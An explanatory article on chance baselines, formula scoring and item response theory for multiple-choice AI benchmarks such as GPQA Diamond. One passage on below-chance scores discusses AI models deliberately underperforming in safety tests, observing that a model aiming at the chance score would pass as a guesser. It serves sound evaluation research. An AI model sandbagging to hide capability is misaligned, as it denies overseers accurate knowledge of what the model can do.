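# Correcting for guessing in multiple-choice claims of expert-level AI

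## What a multiple-choice score contains

Developers and outside testers often measure what an AI model knows with multiple-choice tests, in which the model must pick one answer from a short list. If it does at least as well as human specialists did, people may describe it as "at expert level" in the subject. But part of its score can come from lucky guesses, partial knowledge, or hints in the wording of the options rather than from expertise.

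Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly designed in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and automatic scoring machines later spread it through schools and universities. AI researchers first borrowed questions from human exams, then began to write their own. Balepur and colleagues count 71% of the tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 report as multiple-choice. Each question has a set of options, one of which is right. The wrong options are called distractors, and they should look plausible to someone who misunderstands the subject.

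GPQA Diamond is a good test to examine because developers have quoted it so often. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and its science questions are meant to be ones that a clever outsider could not answer with a search engine. The Diamond subset has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen from a larger set of 448 because expert validators answered them correctly and most non-experts got them wrong.

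### Running and scoring the test

An evaluator inserts each question and its options into a fixed template, sends the result to the model, and extracts a letter from the reply. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a template that includes an instruction to finish with a line such as "Answer: A". A script searches the reply for that pattern and, if it finds nothing, tries eight looser ones. It takes the last match, so if the model changes its answer partway through the reply, the final answer is the one scored.

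Other evaluators word the template differently. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four widely used software packages and finds four different prompts for the same 198 questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant with so few questions.

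In an older method, the model writes nothing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so an evaluator can compute how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as the model's answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics with three options per question, uses this method for models whose weights are public. It adds up the log-probabilities of the pieces of each option and divides by the number of pieces, so that an option's length does not affect the result. For closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see, it uses written replies. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, written replies have been standard for finished models since about 2024.

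The choice of method can matter greatly, especially for weak models. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three ways of running MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% when the evaluator read the letter the model generated and 48.8% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answers. With the same change of method, GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 25.6%, about the level of blind guessing, to 33.3%, well above it. Comparing probabilities also forces the model to choose one of the options. In Hugging Face's illustration, the most probable next word was not an option, but the model still earned a point because the correct letter was the most probable of the four.

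However evaluators obtain the answers, they nearly always give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then divide the total by the number of questions. This is number-right scoring, and AI papers usually call the result "accuracy". A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a test-taker who wants a high score should answer every question.

### The chance baseline

A test-taker who picks uniformly at random among k options has a 1/k chance of answering a question correctly, whichever option is right. The expected score over a whole test is therefore also 1/k. This chance baseline is 25% with four options, 33% with the three options of CompMath-MCQ, and 10% with the ten options of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A score of 35% is almost uninformative on a test with three or four options but quite informative on MMLU-Pro.

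A blind guesser will rarely score exactly the baseline. On GPQA Diamond, the expected number of correct guesses is 49.5 out of 198, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6 questions. That is 3 percentage points, so roughly 95% of blind guessers would score between 19% and 31% on a single pass. The lowest score in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking of 138 model versions by the AI testing company Vals AI, is 27.02%, well inside that range. GPT 3.5 scored 30.56%, near the top of the range.

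Some models score below chance. Epoch AI measured averages of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b over repeated runs, because those models often failed to give the answer in the required form and the script counted every such reply as wrong. So a score near 25% could come from a model that guesses throughout, or from one that knows a fair amount but loses points for formatting.

### Four ways to a right answer

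Here is an invented question.

*A guitarist tightens a string and its note rises. Why?*

- A) The string gets heavier.
- B) Waves travel faster along a tighter string, so it vibrates more times per second.
- C) The air around the string gets denser.
- D) The string gets longer.

The right answer is B. One test-taker knows how tension affects the speed of waves on a string and would have given this answer without seeing the options.

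Another test-taker has never learned that, but has played a guitar and knows that the thick, heavy strings give the low notes and that a longer string sounds lower. That rules out A and D. With two options left, a blind pick succeeds half the time. This partial knowledge is enough to discard some distractors but not to settle the answer. In general, ruling out r distractors in a question with k options raises the probability of guessing correctly from 1/k to 1/(k − r).

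A third test-taker knows nothing about sound but notices that B is by far the longest option and the only one that explains a mechanism. A question writer trying to make the right answer indisputable can easily make it the longest, and someone who has seen many tests can exploit that habit. This test-taker would choose B without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues call such clues shortcuts and trace them to question writers' habits and accidental patterns in the data. They treat a model's success with the options alone as a sign that a test may contain shortcuts.

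The last one picks a letter blindly and is right one time in four.

A correct answer earns the same point whether the model knew it, narrowed down the options or guessed, so models that know different amounts can get the same total. On a four-option test, a model that knows 50% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest has an expected score of 50 + 12.5 = 62.5%. A model that knows only 40%, can narrow another 30% down to two options, and guesses blindly on the remaining 30% has an expected score of 40 + 15 + 7.5 = 62.5%. If a user asked both models the same questions without options, the first would answer 50% correctly and the second 40%.

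Whether partial knowledge contaminates a score depends partly on what the score is for. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tests six alternative scoring schemes on AI models, gives medical diagnosis by exclusion as a real use for the ability to rule out wrong answers. But ruling out answers this way requires a list of candidates, which most work doesn't provide. The same case can't be made for using clues in the options, since those clues exist only on the test.

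A model may also appear to know an answer that it only memorised after seeing the test question during training. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension test. Memorised answers raise the score just as knowledge does, and no adjustment for guessing will remove their effect.

### Where GPQA Diamond scores stand

By late 2026 the best models were close to the maximum score. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. It has since stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a newer and slightly higher score, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap between 95.45% and 96.3% is less than two questions, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the order of the leaders.

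On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index of model ability as "saturated", meaning that the top models now score too similarly to be told apart. The firm still runs the test on new releases and reports the results separately.

Lucky guesses can account for only a small part of a score of 95.45%, which corresponds to nine misses. A blind guesser on four options misses three times for every hit on average, so even if all nine misses were blind guesses, only about three of the right answers would be lucky (testers' standard correction formula uses this reasoning). Partial knowledge could account for somewhat more, because a model that guesses between two remaining options misses about once for every hit, and nine misses would then go with about nine lucky hits. The effect of clues is harder to bound, because a clue that works every time produces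 no misses. Each of these allowances is several times larger for a model or a group of people scoring in the 60s.

### Three claims made from a score

The weakest claim is that a model does better than chance. Checking it requires the score, the number of options and the number of questions. On one pass through GPQA Diamond, a score much above 31% would be hard to attribute to luck alone. A model with such a score might know some science or might only have picked up on clues, and to tell which, an evaluator has to run the test again with the questions hidden.

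A claim that a model equals experts needs an expert norm, meaning the score of a defined group of human experts on the same test. For a sound comparison, the experts should be specialists in the subjects the test covers. They should answer the same questions as the model under known conditions, with the same options and the same reasons to guess when unsure. Both scores need a margin of error.

Artificial Analysis gives GPQA Diamond scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web. The 65% cannot be the validators' own score on these 198 questions, since the makers kept only questions that the validators had answered correctly. Taken at face value, 65% is no longer a demanding mark. In the Vals AI ranking, 105 of the 138 entries exceed it, including GPT 4.1 Mini, a small model released in 2025. Few people would call all 105 expert scientists, so either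 the bar is lower than the word "expert" suggests or the test covers only part of what experts do, and probably both.

The most consequential claim is that a model has passed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has said further safeguards or review apply. These thresholds usually concern what somebody could do with the model's help, and a test score is at best indirect evidence of that. Using a score to support the claim requires an account of who might cause harm and by which steps, a reason to think the test measures ability at one of those steps, and a serious attempt to get the model's best performance.

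In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse has separate parts on threat modelling, testing by outsiders and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms. "Additional static evaluations" come after the threshold assessment. Some threshold claims rest on tests without answer options, where guessing letters can't raise the score. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. On two of the company's tests, which require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and 42.4%.

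### Why the format persists

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run and their grading is objective. A script compares the model's letter with the one in the answer key, so no human or second model has to judge whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. Anyone with the answer key can check the result. The tests also resemble exams people already trust, which makes comparisons with humans easy to set up and explain.

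The leading composite rankings have nonetheless started to move away from multiple choice. None of the nine tests in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is multiple-choice; they require open answers, working code or finished documents. More specialised evaluations still use the format, sometimes with changes to address its weaknesses. According to Artificial Analysis, its Decision Index includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, with an added option to decline. Another part of that index checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are reordered.

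Balepur and colleagues object mainly that picking an answer is a different skill from producing one, and they estimate that more than 90% of what users ask of chatbots calls for producing. *Check The Scoreboard* instead criticizes number-right scoring, which gives a lucky guess the same credit as real understanding. Under that rule, a test-taker who rules out all but two options and then picks the wrong one also gets the same score as one who had no idea.

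## What the correction formula assumes and changes

The oldest remedy for lucky guesses subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. Psychometricians call this formula scoring, or correction for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, traces it to early critics of multiple-choice tests, who thought points won by guessing were undeserved. They also thought the scores were too high, because people did worse on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests.

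### Deriving the formula

Assume that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or picks evenly among all k options. If they guess on G questions, then on average G/k of the guesses are right and G(k − 1)/k are wrong, which is one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. Nobody can observe G. But anyone can count the wrong answers, W, and under this assumption every wrong answer is a failed guess. The expected number of lucky answers is therefore W/(k − 1). Subtracting it from the number of right answers, R, gives

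formula score = R − W/(k − 1)

With four options, each wrong answer subtracts a third of a point. Somebody who guesses blindly on all 40 questions of a test should get 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. In one of Frary's examples, somebody takes a test of 50 five-option questions, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. Twelve wrong answers imply 15 guesses, three of them lucky, so the formula score is 25 − 3 = 22.

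AI evaluators usually require an answer to every question. With N questions and no blanks, W = N − R. Writing p for the number-right score R/N and dividing the formula score by N gives

p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

The right-hand side is the chance-corrected score. It measures how far a test-taker got from the chance baseline towards a perfect score, so blind guessing earns 0 on average and answering every question correctly earns 1.

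### The GPQA Diamond figures after correction

On a four-option test with no blanks, the correction lowers a score by a third of the error rate. Applied to the human scores that Artificial Analysis gives for GPQA Diamond, and to a model at 95%, it produces these figures:

| | Number-right score | Wrong answers | Deduction | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 66% | 22 points | 12% |
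| Experts with PhDs | 65% | 35% | 11.7 points | 53.3% |
| Model | 95% | 5% | 1.7 points | 93.3% |

The correction barely lowers the near-perfect model's score. It lowers the human groups' scores more because they made most of the errors. The ratio of the model's score to the experts' rises from 1.46 to 1.75, and the ratio of the experts' score to the non-experts' rises from 1.9 to 4.4. In this comparison, lucky guesses inflate the experts' uncorrected score more than the model's, and the non-experts' score most of all.

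The correction also widens the gap between the model and the experts from 30 points to 40. This isn't new evidence for the model, because the correction increases every difference between scores by a third.

### What stays the same on one test

For a fixed k and no blanks, the chance-corrected score is a straight-line function of the number-right score:

p′ = ap − b, where a = k/(k − 1) and b = 1/(k − 1)

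Since *a* is positive, the correction can't change the order of the test-takers. It multiplies both the difference between any two scores and the standard error of that difference by *a*. A significance test divides the difference by its standard error, so its result stays the same.

The correction also leaves unchanged the proportion by which the model reduces the experts' error rate, (model − expert)/(1 − expert). Because 1 − p′ = a(1 − p), the correction multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. On the GPQA figures, the proportion is 30/35 before correction and 40/46.7 after, or 86% both times. The experts' error rate is seven times the model's on either scale, so a comparison of error rates is safer to quote than a comparison of scores.

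Correcting for guessing therefore cannot overturn a finding that a model outscored experts on the same test if both answered every question. A critic of such a finding needs another objection, such as clues in the options or the conditions under which the experts took the test.

Frary calls the straight-line relationship "of little practical importance" because people nearly always leave some questions blank when wrong answers lose them points. In AI testing, however, there are normally no blanks.

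Correcting only one side's scores for guessing can reverse a comparison between AI and people. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, gave 15 AI models VLAT, a 53-question test of chart reading. The human average from the original VLAT study is 65.50% uncorrected and 51.91% corrected. With a plain prompt, four of the models had uncorrected scores between those two numbers, including Llama4-Maverick at 60.58%. Lee and colleagues' main comparison uses uncorrected scores for both models and people, so all four fall below the human average. The same four would seem to outperform people if only the human average were corrected.

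The correction also widens error bars by a factor of k/(k − 1). A score of 65% on 198 four-option questions has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. After correction, the score is 53.3% with a standard error of 4.5 points, so using the old error bar with the new score would overstate its precision.

### Comparing tests with different numbers of options

The correction is more useful when tests have different numbers of options. Scores of 64.4% on three options, 60% on four and 52% on ten all become 46.7%. Without the correction, a model's drop from 60% on a four-option test to 52% on a ten-option test would make the second test's questions seem harder, when fewer lucky guesses could explain the whole drop.

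Equal corrected scores on two tests don't show equal ability, since one test's questions may be harder. A correction based on ten options also removes too little if five of them are so implausible that nobody picks them, because a guesser then scores 20% rather than 10%.

Some AI benchmarks from 2026 report corrected scores for this reason. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer the artistic intent behind films, paintings, stage performances and games. Its single-answer questions have between four and eight options, so the corrected measure uses each question's own k and then averages the results. As a check, the results table includes random answering, which scores 13.55% in overall accuracy, a measure that also covers select-all questions, and 0.02% on the corrected single-answer measure. The video model TimeChat has an overall accuracy of 14.42%, less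 than a percentage point above random answering. On the corrected measure, human experts score 90.98% and the best model scores 68.57%.

Correcting question by question is guaranteed to preserve rankings only when every question has the same number of options. On a question with k options, a right answer instead of a wrong one adds k/(k − 1) to the total, which is 1.33 points with four options but only 1.14 with eight. Suppose model A gets seven more four-option questions right than model B, while B gets eight more eight-option questions right than A. A then has the higher corrected score, although B has more right answers in all.

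The same correction works when a test measures something other than knowledge. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ask models to produce something with a stated property and then to judge whether it has that property. Chance agreement is 1/2 on their yes-or-no tests and lower on tests with more choices, so the researchers rescale every agreement rate to put chance at zero.

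### Select-all questions and mixed formats

A select-all question does not state how many options are right, and the test-taker earns a point only by judging every option correctly. With five options, at least one of them right, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers. The chance baseline for guessing uniformly among them is 1/31, or 3.2%.

Suppose that experts average 22% on such a test. That is nearly seven times the chance baseline, though it would be below chance on a four-option test. On 100 questions, a blind guesser would average about three right answers, with a standard deviation of less than two, so luck alone would almost never produce 22. Correcting for guessing lowers the experts' average by less than three points, to 19.4%.

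Select-all questions give no credit for most partial knowledge, so a score of 22% still doesn't mean that experts know about a fifth of the material. If an expert judges each of the five options separately and is right with probability q, the chance of getting all five right is q⁵. A score of 22% then corresponds to a q of 74%, and a model that scores 44% has a q of 85%. These conversions are rough because real judgements about options in the same question aren't independent, but they suggest how all-or-nothing marking can turn a moderate advantage into a doubled score.

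The 1/31 figure also assumes that the guesser has no idea how many options are right. If question writers usually make three of the five options right, someone who always ticks three will get those questions right one time in ten. Fan and colleagues' select-all questions have two to four right options, and they report a score of 6.04% on them for random guessing.

Partial credit raises the score expected from guessing. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests whether models can interpret sensor readings from industrial robots, includes questions with four statements to mark true or false and gives a quarter of a point for each correct mark. Guessing at random earns 50% on average on these questions, but would earn about 6% if credit required all four marks to be correct.

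Partial credit can also reward indiscriminate ticking. On the game questions in Fan and colleagues' test, the model LongVU ticked 91.65% of the right options, but also so many wrong ones that it got only 1.72% of the questions exactly right. It still scored 67.64% on F1, a common partial-credit measure that combines the share of right options ticked with the share of ticks that were right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 18.36% of the questions exactly right but had a lower F1 score of 59.59%.

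FactoryBench uses (s − E)/(1 − E) to combine formats in one average, where s is the score on a question and E is the score expected from guessing. E is 1/k for a single-answer question with k options and 1/2 for the true-or-false marks. It is 1/4 for putting four items in order, since a random ordering places one item correctly on average. Written answers have no guessing baseline because there is no fixed set of answers to pick from at random, so FactoryBench leaves those scores uncorrected and reports them separately.

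The corrected score is accurate only if E is, as FactoryBench's forecasting questions show. FactoryBench accepts numerical answers within a margin, set so that a guess drawn uniformly from the plausible range would earn 1/4 on average. The forecasting questions ask for a robot's future readings, which change slowly, so continuing the recent trend often gives an answer within the margin. A simple linear regression, which should have scored about zero, got a corrected score of 37.2% on these questions. Every model's average for that level of the test is therefore too high. FactoryBench reports the scores unchanged and keeps the regression in the chart for comparison.

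FactoryBench also shows how much corrected and uncorrected scores can differ. On the first level, which tests reading the machine's current state, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest corrected score, at 11.8%. The human expert scored 96.2% on that level, but that score is uncorrected and comes from a sample of questions on which the best model scored 71.2%.

### Scores above and below chance

To claim that a score is above chance, an evaluator should check how often a blind guesser would do at least as well. The number of correct guesses on N questions with k options each follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/k, so the chance of getting R or more right is the sum of the binomial probabilities from R to N. On GPQA Diamond, a blind guesser gets at least 61 questions right (30.8%) about 4% of the time, and scores at least 34% about three times in a thousand. On a test with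 only 20 four-option questions, a blind guesser gets at least seven right (35%) about a fifth of the time.

The number of models tested also matters. If all 138 entries in Vals AI's ranking were blind guessers, about five would get at least 61 answers right on GPQA Diamond. An evaluator who picks the best of many weak models needs a stricter cutoff.

The test also assumes that guesses are unrelated to the positions of the right answers. That can fail if the answer key and the model favour the same positions. Fan and colleagues examined 28 models on questions with five or more options. The models chose the first option 30.9% of the time, although it was right only 15.9% of the time. This habit lowered their scores on these questions, but if the key had favoured the first position, it would have raised them above 1/k without any knowledge of the answers.

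Scores far below chance deserve as much attention as high ones. A blind guesser on four options gets all 20 questions of a short test wrong only 0.3% of the time. A test-taker who scores far below chance must be steering away from the right answers, and knowing them is one way to do that. Someone who knows a share m of the answers, gets those wrong on purpose and guesses the rest among k options has an expected score of (1 − m)/k, which corrects to −m/(k − 1). On a four-option test, a score of 10% corrects to −20%, which would fit a person hiding knowledge of 60% of the answers. This matters for safety testing, where evaluators worry that a model may underperform deliberately. However, a below-chance score would reveal only a clumsy attempt, because a model that aimed for 25% would look like a guesser.

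Lee and colleagues give an innocent example of a negative corrected score in humans. They drew charts that contradicted well-known facts and asked 30 people 48 questions about them, without mentioning the contradictions. One option agreed with the chart and another with the real world. People scored 60.76% when marked by the chart, or 53.71% after correction. The same answers earned a corrected score of −9.46% when marked by the real-world facts. Random answering would have matched those facts more often, so people were reading the charts.

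A model can score well below chance for reasons other than deliberately avoiding answers it knows. Two of the video models in Fan and colleagues' comparison got none of the select-all questions exactly right, while random answering gets 6.04%. A model that always ticks a single option would score zero, because each of those questions has at least two right answers. Replies in the wrong form can also push a score below chance, as they did for two models that Epoch AI tested. A shared misconception can have the same effect if the question writer has built a distractor around it. An evaluator would want to read a model's replies and see which distractors it chose before concluding that it is hiding what it knows.

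Replacing negative scores with zero hides all of this. When each question is answered only once, it undoes the correction entirely, because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as in number-right scoring. Lee and colleagues set the AI models' negative scores to zero only after combining the answers to 120 orderings of each question's options, so most of the correction should survive. For the human result above, they kept negative scores to detect performance below chance.

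### Partial knowledge and misconceptions

The know-or-guess assumption leaves out two common states of mind, one of which is partial knowledge. Frary considers somebody who can't answer any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one distractor in each. Guessing among the remaining three options should give five right answers and ten wrong ones, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔. In general, ruling out r distractors and guessing among the rest earns an expected r/((k − r)(k − 1)) points per question, which is zero only when r is zero. With four options and two ruled out, it is a third of a point.

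The formula under-corrects when a model has partial knowledge. It lowers the scores of both hypothetical models in the previous section from 62.5% to 50%. This is right for the first model, which answered 50% of the questions without guessing. The second answered only 40% without guessing, so its corrected score still includes 10 points from partial knowledge.

The formula over-corrects when wrong answers come from misconceptions. Someone who knows 60% of the answers and sincerely believes wrong answers to the other 40% gains nothing from guessing, but the formula still cuts their score from 60% to 46.7%.

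How much this matters depends on the score. The next table shows how many answers each group would have known under three explanations of its errors on GPQA Diamond.

| | Number-right score | All errors are misconceptions | All errors are blind guesses | All errors are even choices between two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 34% | 12% | impossible |
| Experts with PhDs | 65% | 65% | 53.3% | 30% |
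| Model | 95% | 95% | 93.3% | 90% |

The last column is impossible for the non-experts because 66% wrong answers would imply that another 66% were right by luck. Scores under the three explanations differ by five points for the model and 35 for the experts, and the formula's 53.3% is one value in the experts' range. Most of the uncertainty about the model's lead over experts therefore comes from the experts' score. The true mixture of errors is unknown and could differ between people and models.

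Wainer (1981), in *Are We Correct for Guessing in the Wrong Direction?*, argued that the usual correction tends to penalise test-takers and gave reasons for changing its direction. Tallmadge (1982), in *The Correction for Guessing*, also argued against it, citing people who have nothing to gain from a good score and so guess at random on questions they could have got right. Their scores are already too low, and correction lowers them further. The same could happen to an expert norm if the experts had little reason to try.

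### The dispute over penalties

Educational testers argued for decades over whether to use formula scoring. Frederic Lord, its most prominent defender, called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974) and offered a different justification, which he published as a journal article the following year. The thesis *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* states his premise that when wrong answers lose points, test-takers leave blank only those questions on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random. If that is true, the formula score is a more precise estimate of ability than the number-right score.

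The penalty in formula scoring improves measurement only by persuading people to leave questions blank instead of guessing, which removes luck from their scores. A blind guess is worth zero points on average, with a variance of 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. Thirty blind guesses on four-option questions would therefore add luck with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points to a person's total, while thirty blanks would add none.

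Frary's annotated bibliography records conflicting findings on whether people behave as Lord's premise requires. In 1977, Cross and Frary asked people to answer the questions they had left blank. The participants did better than chance, and how much they gained was related to personality. Rowley and Traub reported in the same year that people who believe they know nothing about a question can still beat chance on it. In 1984, Angoff and Schrader used large samples and found no reason to think that people knew anything about the questions they left blank. Albanese then reanalysed their data and found that people did better than chance in one phase of the study. A 1973 review by Diamond and Evans had already described a wide range of seemingly contradictory results and listed weaknesses in the methods behind them.

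If people leave questions blank despite knowing something about them, the penalty favors those who are willing to guess. On average, a blind guess leaves the score unchanged and an informed guess raises it, so people maximize their expected score by answering every question, or at least every one they have any inkling about. Timid people who leave such questions blank score lower on average than equally knowledgeable people who answer them. Frary gives one exception, which he finds no more desirable. A timid person with misconceptions gains by leaving questions blank.

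In three experiments reported in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, Bereby-Meyer and colleagues asked people how certain they would need to be before answering a question. The participants' readiness to guess depended on how the researchers framed the scoring rule.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, analysed such incentives and concluded that testers should use number-right scoring. It discourages blanks and is robust to differences in people's motivation and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2005), in *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests*, went further, calling the penalising of errors "irrational" and saying that better alternatives exist.

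Defenders can reply that the gain in precision is sometimes real. *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999) compared the two methods on true-or-false tests for second- and third-year students. Number-right scores were less biased but also less reliable. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.72 with formula scoring and 0.66 with number-right scoring in one comparison, and 0.74 and 0.66 in the other. Lord (1962) had pointed out in *Formula Scoring and Validity* that a small loss on the usual scale of correlations may be large in terms of test length. By the standard formula relating reliability to length, a number-right test would have to be about a third longer to make up the first difference and almost half longer to make up the second.

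In a later theoretical model, which the Paris School of Economics summarises, the two methods estimate ability with similar errors. In that model, it is better to reward blanks on a short test, because each lucky guess matters more, but on a long test luck averages out and the tester learns more by getting everyone to answer.

Frary's position is between the two camps. He finds that formula scoring has minimal benefits and harms in most studies, and would reserve it for tests on which many people can't rule out even one option, such as very hard tests with low pass marks or tests that few people have time to finish. He would normally use number-right scoring for classroom and professional licensing exams. The SAT, an American college admissions test, also moved to number-right scoring in 2016, when it stopped deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question.

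Most of this dispute concerns what people do when they may leave a question blank. It has little bearing on AI scores from tests that require an answer to every question, because correcting those scores afterwards can't remove the luck that blanks would have prevented. The correction subtracts the average gain from guessing, so a model that guessed unusually well keeps its advantage over one that didn't. To get the benefit Lord described, an evaluator would have to announce the penalty in advance and let the model leave questions blank. Balepur and colleagues recommend this for AI tests, among other methods. They note that such penalties are rare in human testing because students may become anxious, but they don't object to putting a language model under stress.

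## Guessing parameters fitted to benchmark results

The correction formula deducts the same amount for every wrong answer, as though all four-option questions were equally easy to guess. Item response theory (IRT) lets an evaluator estimate how easy each question is to guess. The evaluator scores each test-taker's answer to each question as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and a program searches for the abilities and question properties that best fit those scores. One of those properties can be the guessing parameter, the probability that a test-taker of very low ability gets the question right.

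### The logistic models

In the one-parameter logistic model (1PL, also called the Rasch model), the probability P of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, P is one half. It climbs towards 1 for abler test-takers and sinks towards 0 for weaker ones, along an S-shaped curve. The two-parameter model (2PL) multiplies the gap by a, the question's discrimination. A large a makes the curve steep, so the question separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds the guessing parameter, c:

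P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Now P sinks towards c instead of 0, and at θ = b it is halfway between c and 1.

Ability and difficulty share a scale that has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of whoever took the test.

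A four-option question might have c = 0.25, a = 1.5 and b = 1. For a weak test-taker at θ = −1, exp(−1.5 × −2) is about 20.1, so P = 0.25 + 0.75/21.1, or about 0.29. At θ = 1, P = 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. At θ = 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05 and P is about 0.96. The weak test-taker does barely better than a blind guesser, so an evaluator learns little from a right answer at that level.

Fisher information measures how much an evaluator learns about a test-taker's ability from one question. The total for a test is the sum over its questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total. Under the 2PL, a question's information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at a²/4 when θ = b. Under the 3PL, the 2PL value is multiplied by (P − c)/P, where P now includes the chance of guessing correctly. For the example question at θ = b, guessing cuts the information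 from 0.56 to 0.56 × 0.375/0.625 = 0.34.

| Ability | Chance of a right answer | Information if c were 0 | Information with c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

When a test-taker's ability equals the question's difficulty (θ = b), an evaluator needs five such questions to learn as much as they would from three without guessing. Guessing removes about seven-eighths of the information for the weak test-taker and a quarter for the strong one.

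IRT can also reorder test-takers, which the correction formula can't do when everyone answers every question on the same test. Under the 1PL, people with the same number of right answers get the same ability estimate, so the ranking matches the number-right score. The 2PL weights each right answer in proportion to the question's a. The 3PL reduces that weight when the answer was probably a lucky guess. A right answer to the example question has a weight of 0.25 when estimating an ability near −1 and 1.48 near 3. The weight near 3 is almost the full 2PL weight of 1.5, so the order of the strongest models should hardly depend on c.

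### Why a fitted value differs from 1/k

In *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, Wang and Bao (2010) fitted the 3PL to the answers of 2,802 students at Ohio State University. The test had 30 mechanics questions with five options each, so blind guessing would give every question a c of 20%. The fitted values ranged from 2% to 34% and averaged 14.5%, and 21 of the 30 were below 20%.

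Wang and Bao suggest that c is low when weak students fall for a tempting distractor instead of picking at random. If so, subtracting a fifth as chance would over-correct. Clues in the options raise c, and a model that beats chance with the question hidden is probably using them. Memorised answers also raise c.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated c for 41,871 questions from 11 AI tests, using a version of the 3PL that also has an upper limit. Average c was highest on ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, and the researchers suggest that the multiple-choice format may be the reason. They also treat an unusually high c on a single question as a warning that models may have seen the answer in training.

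Other results from the same fit make both readings doubtful. HumanEval, which asks for working code and has no answer options to choose from, had a higher average c than GPQA Diamond. The three tests with the highest c were also the three easiest, and a question that even the weakest model can answer will seem to have a high c whether or not any model guessed.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the 3PL separately to 11 language versions of MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems with open answers. The ranking of the problems by the guessing parameter c was moderately consistent across languages, with a concordance of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the problems had no options to guess from, c must have captured some other trait of them.

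IRT can also test the know-or-guess assumption behind the correction formula. If wrong answers were blind guesses, an AI model's choice of distractor would be unrelated to its ability. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate curve to each answer option, using 189 AI models and 31,554 questions from 14 tests. Ranking the models by ability from their wrong answers alone gave nearly the same order as using all the data (rank correlation 0.943), so their errors were far from random. The researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the finding applies to immediate answers.

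### Estimating c without weak test-takers

The guessing parameter is the height of the curve's left end, and only test-takers whose ability is well below a question's difficulty provide evidence about it. Suppose that everyone who takes the example question has an ability between 1 and 3. A curve with no guessing, a = 1.39 and b = 0.63 matches the example question's curve at both ends of that range and differs from it by less than one percentage point in between. Telling the two curves apart would take thousands of answers. It would be easy at θ = −1, where the example question's curve gives a 29% chance of a correct answer and the curve with no guessing gives 9%.

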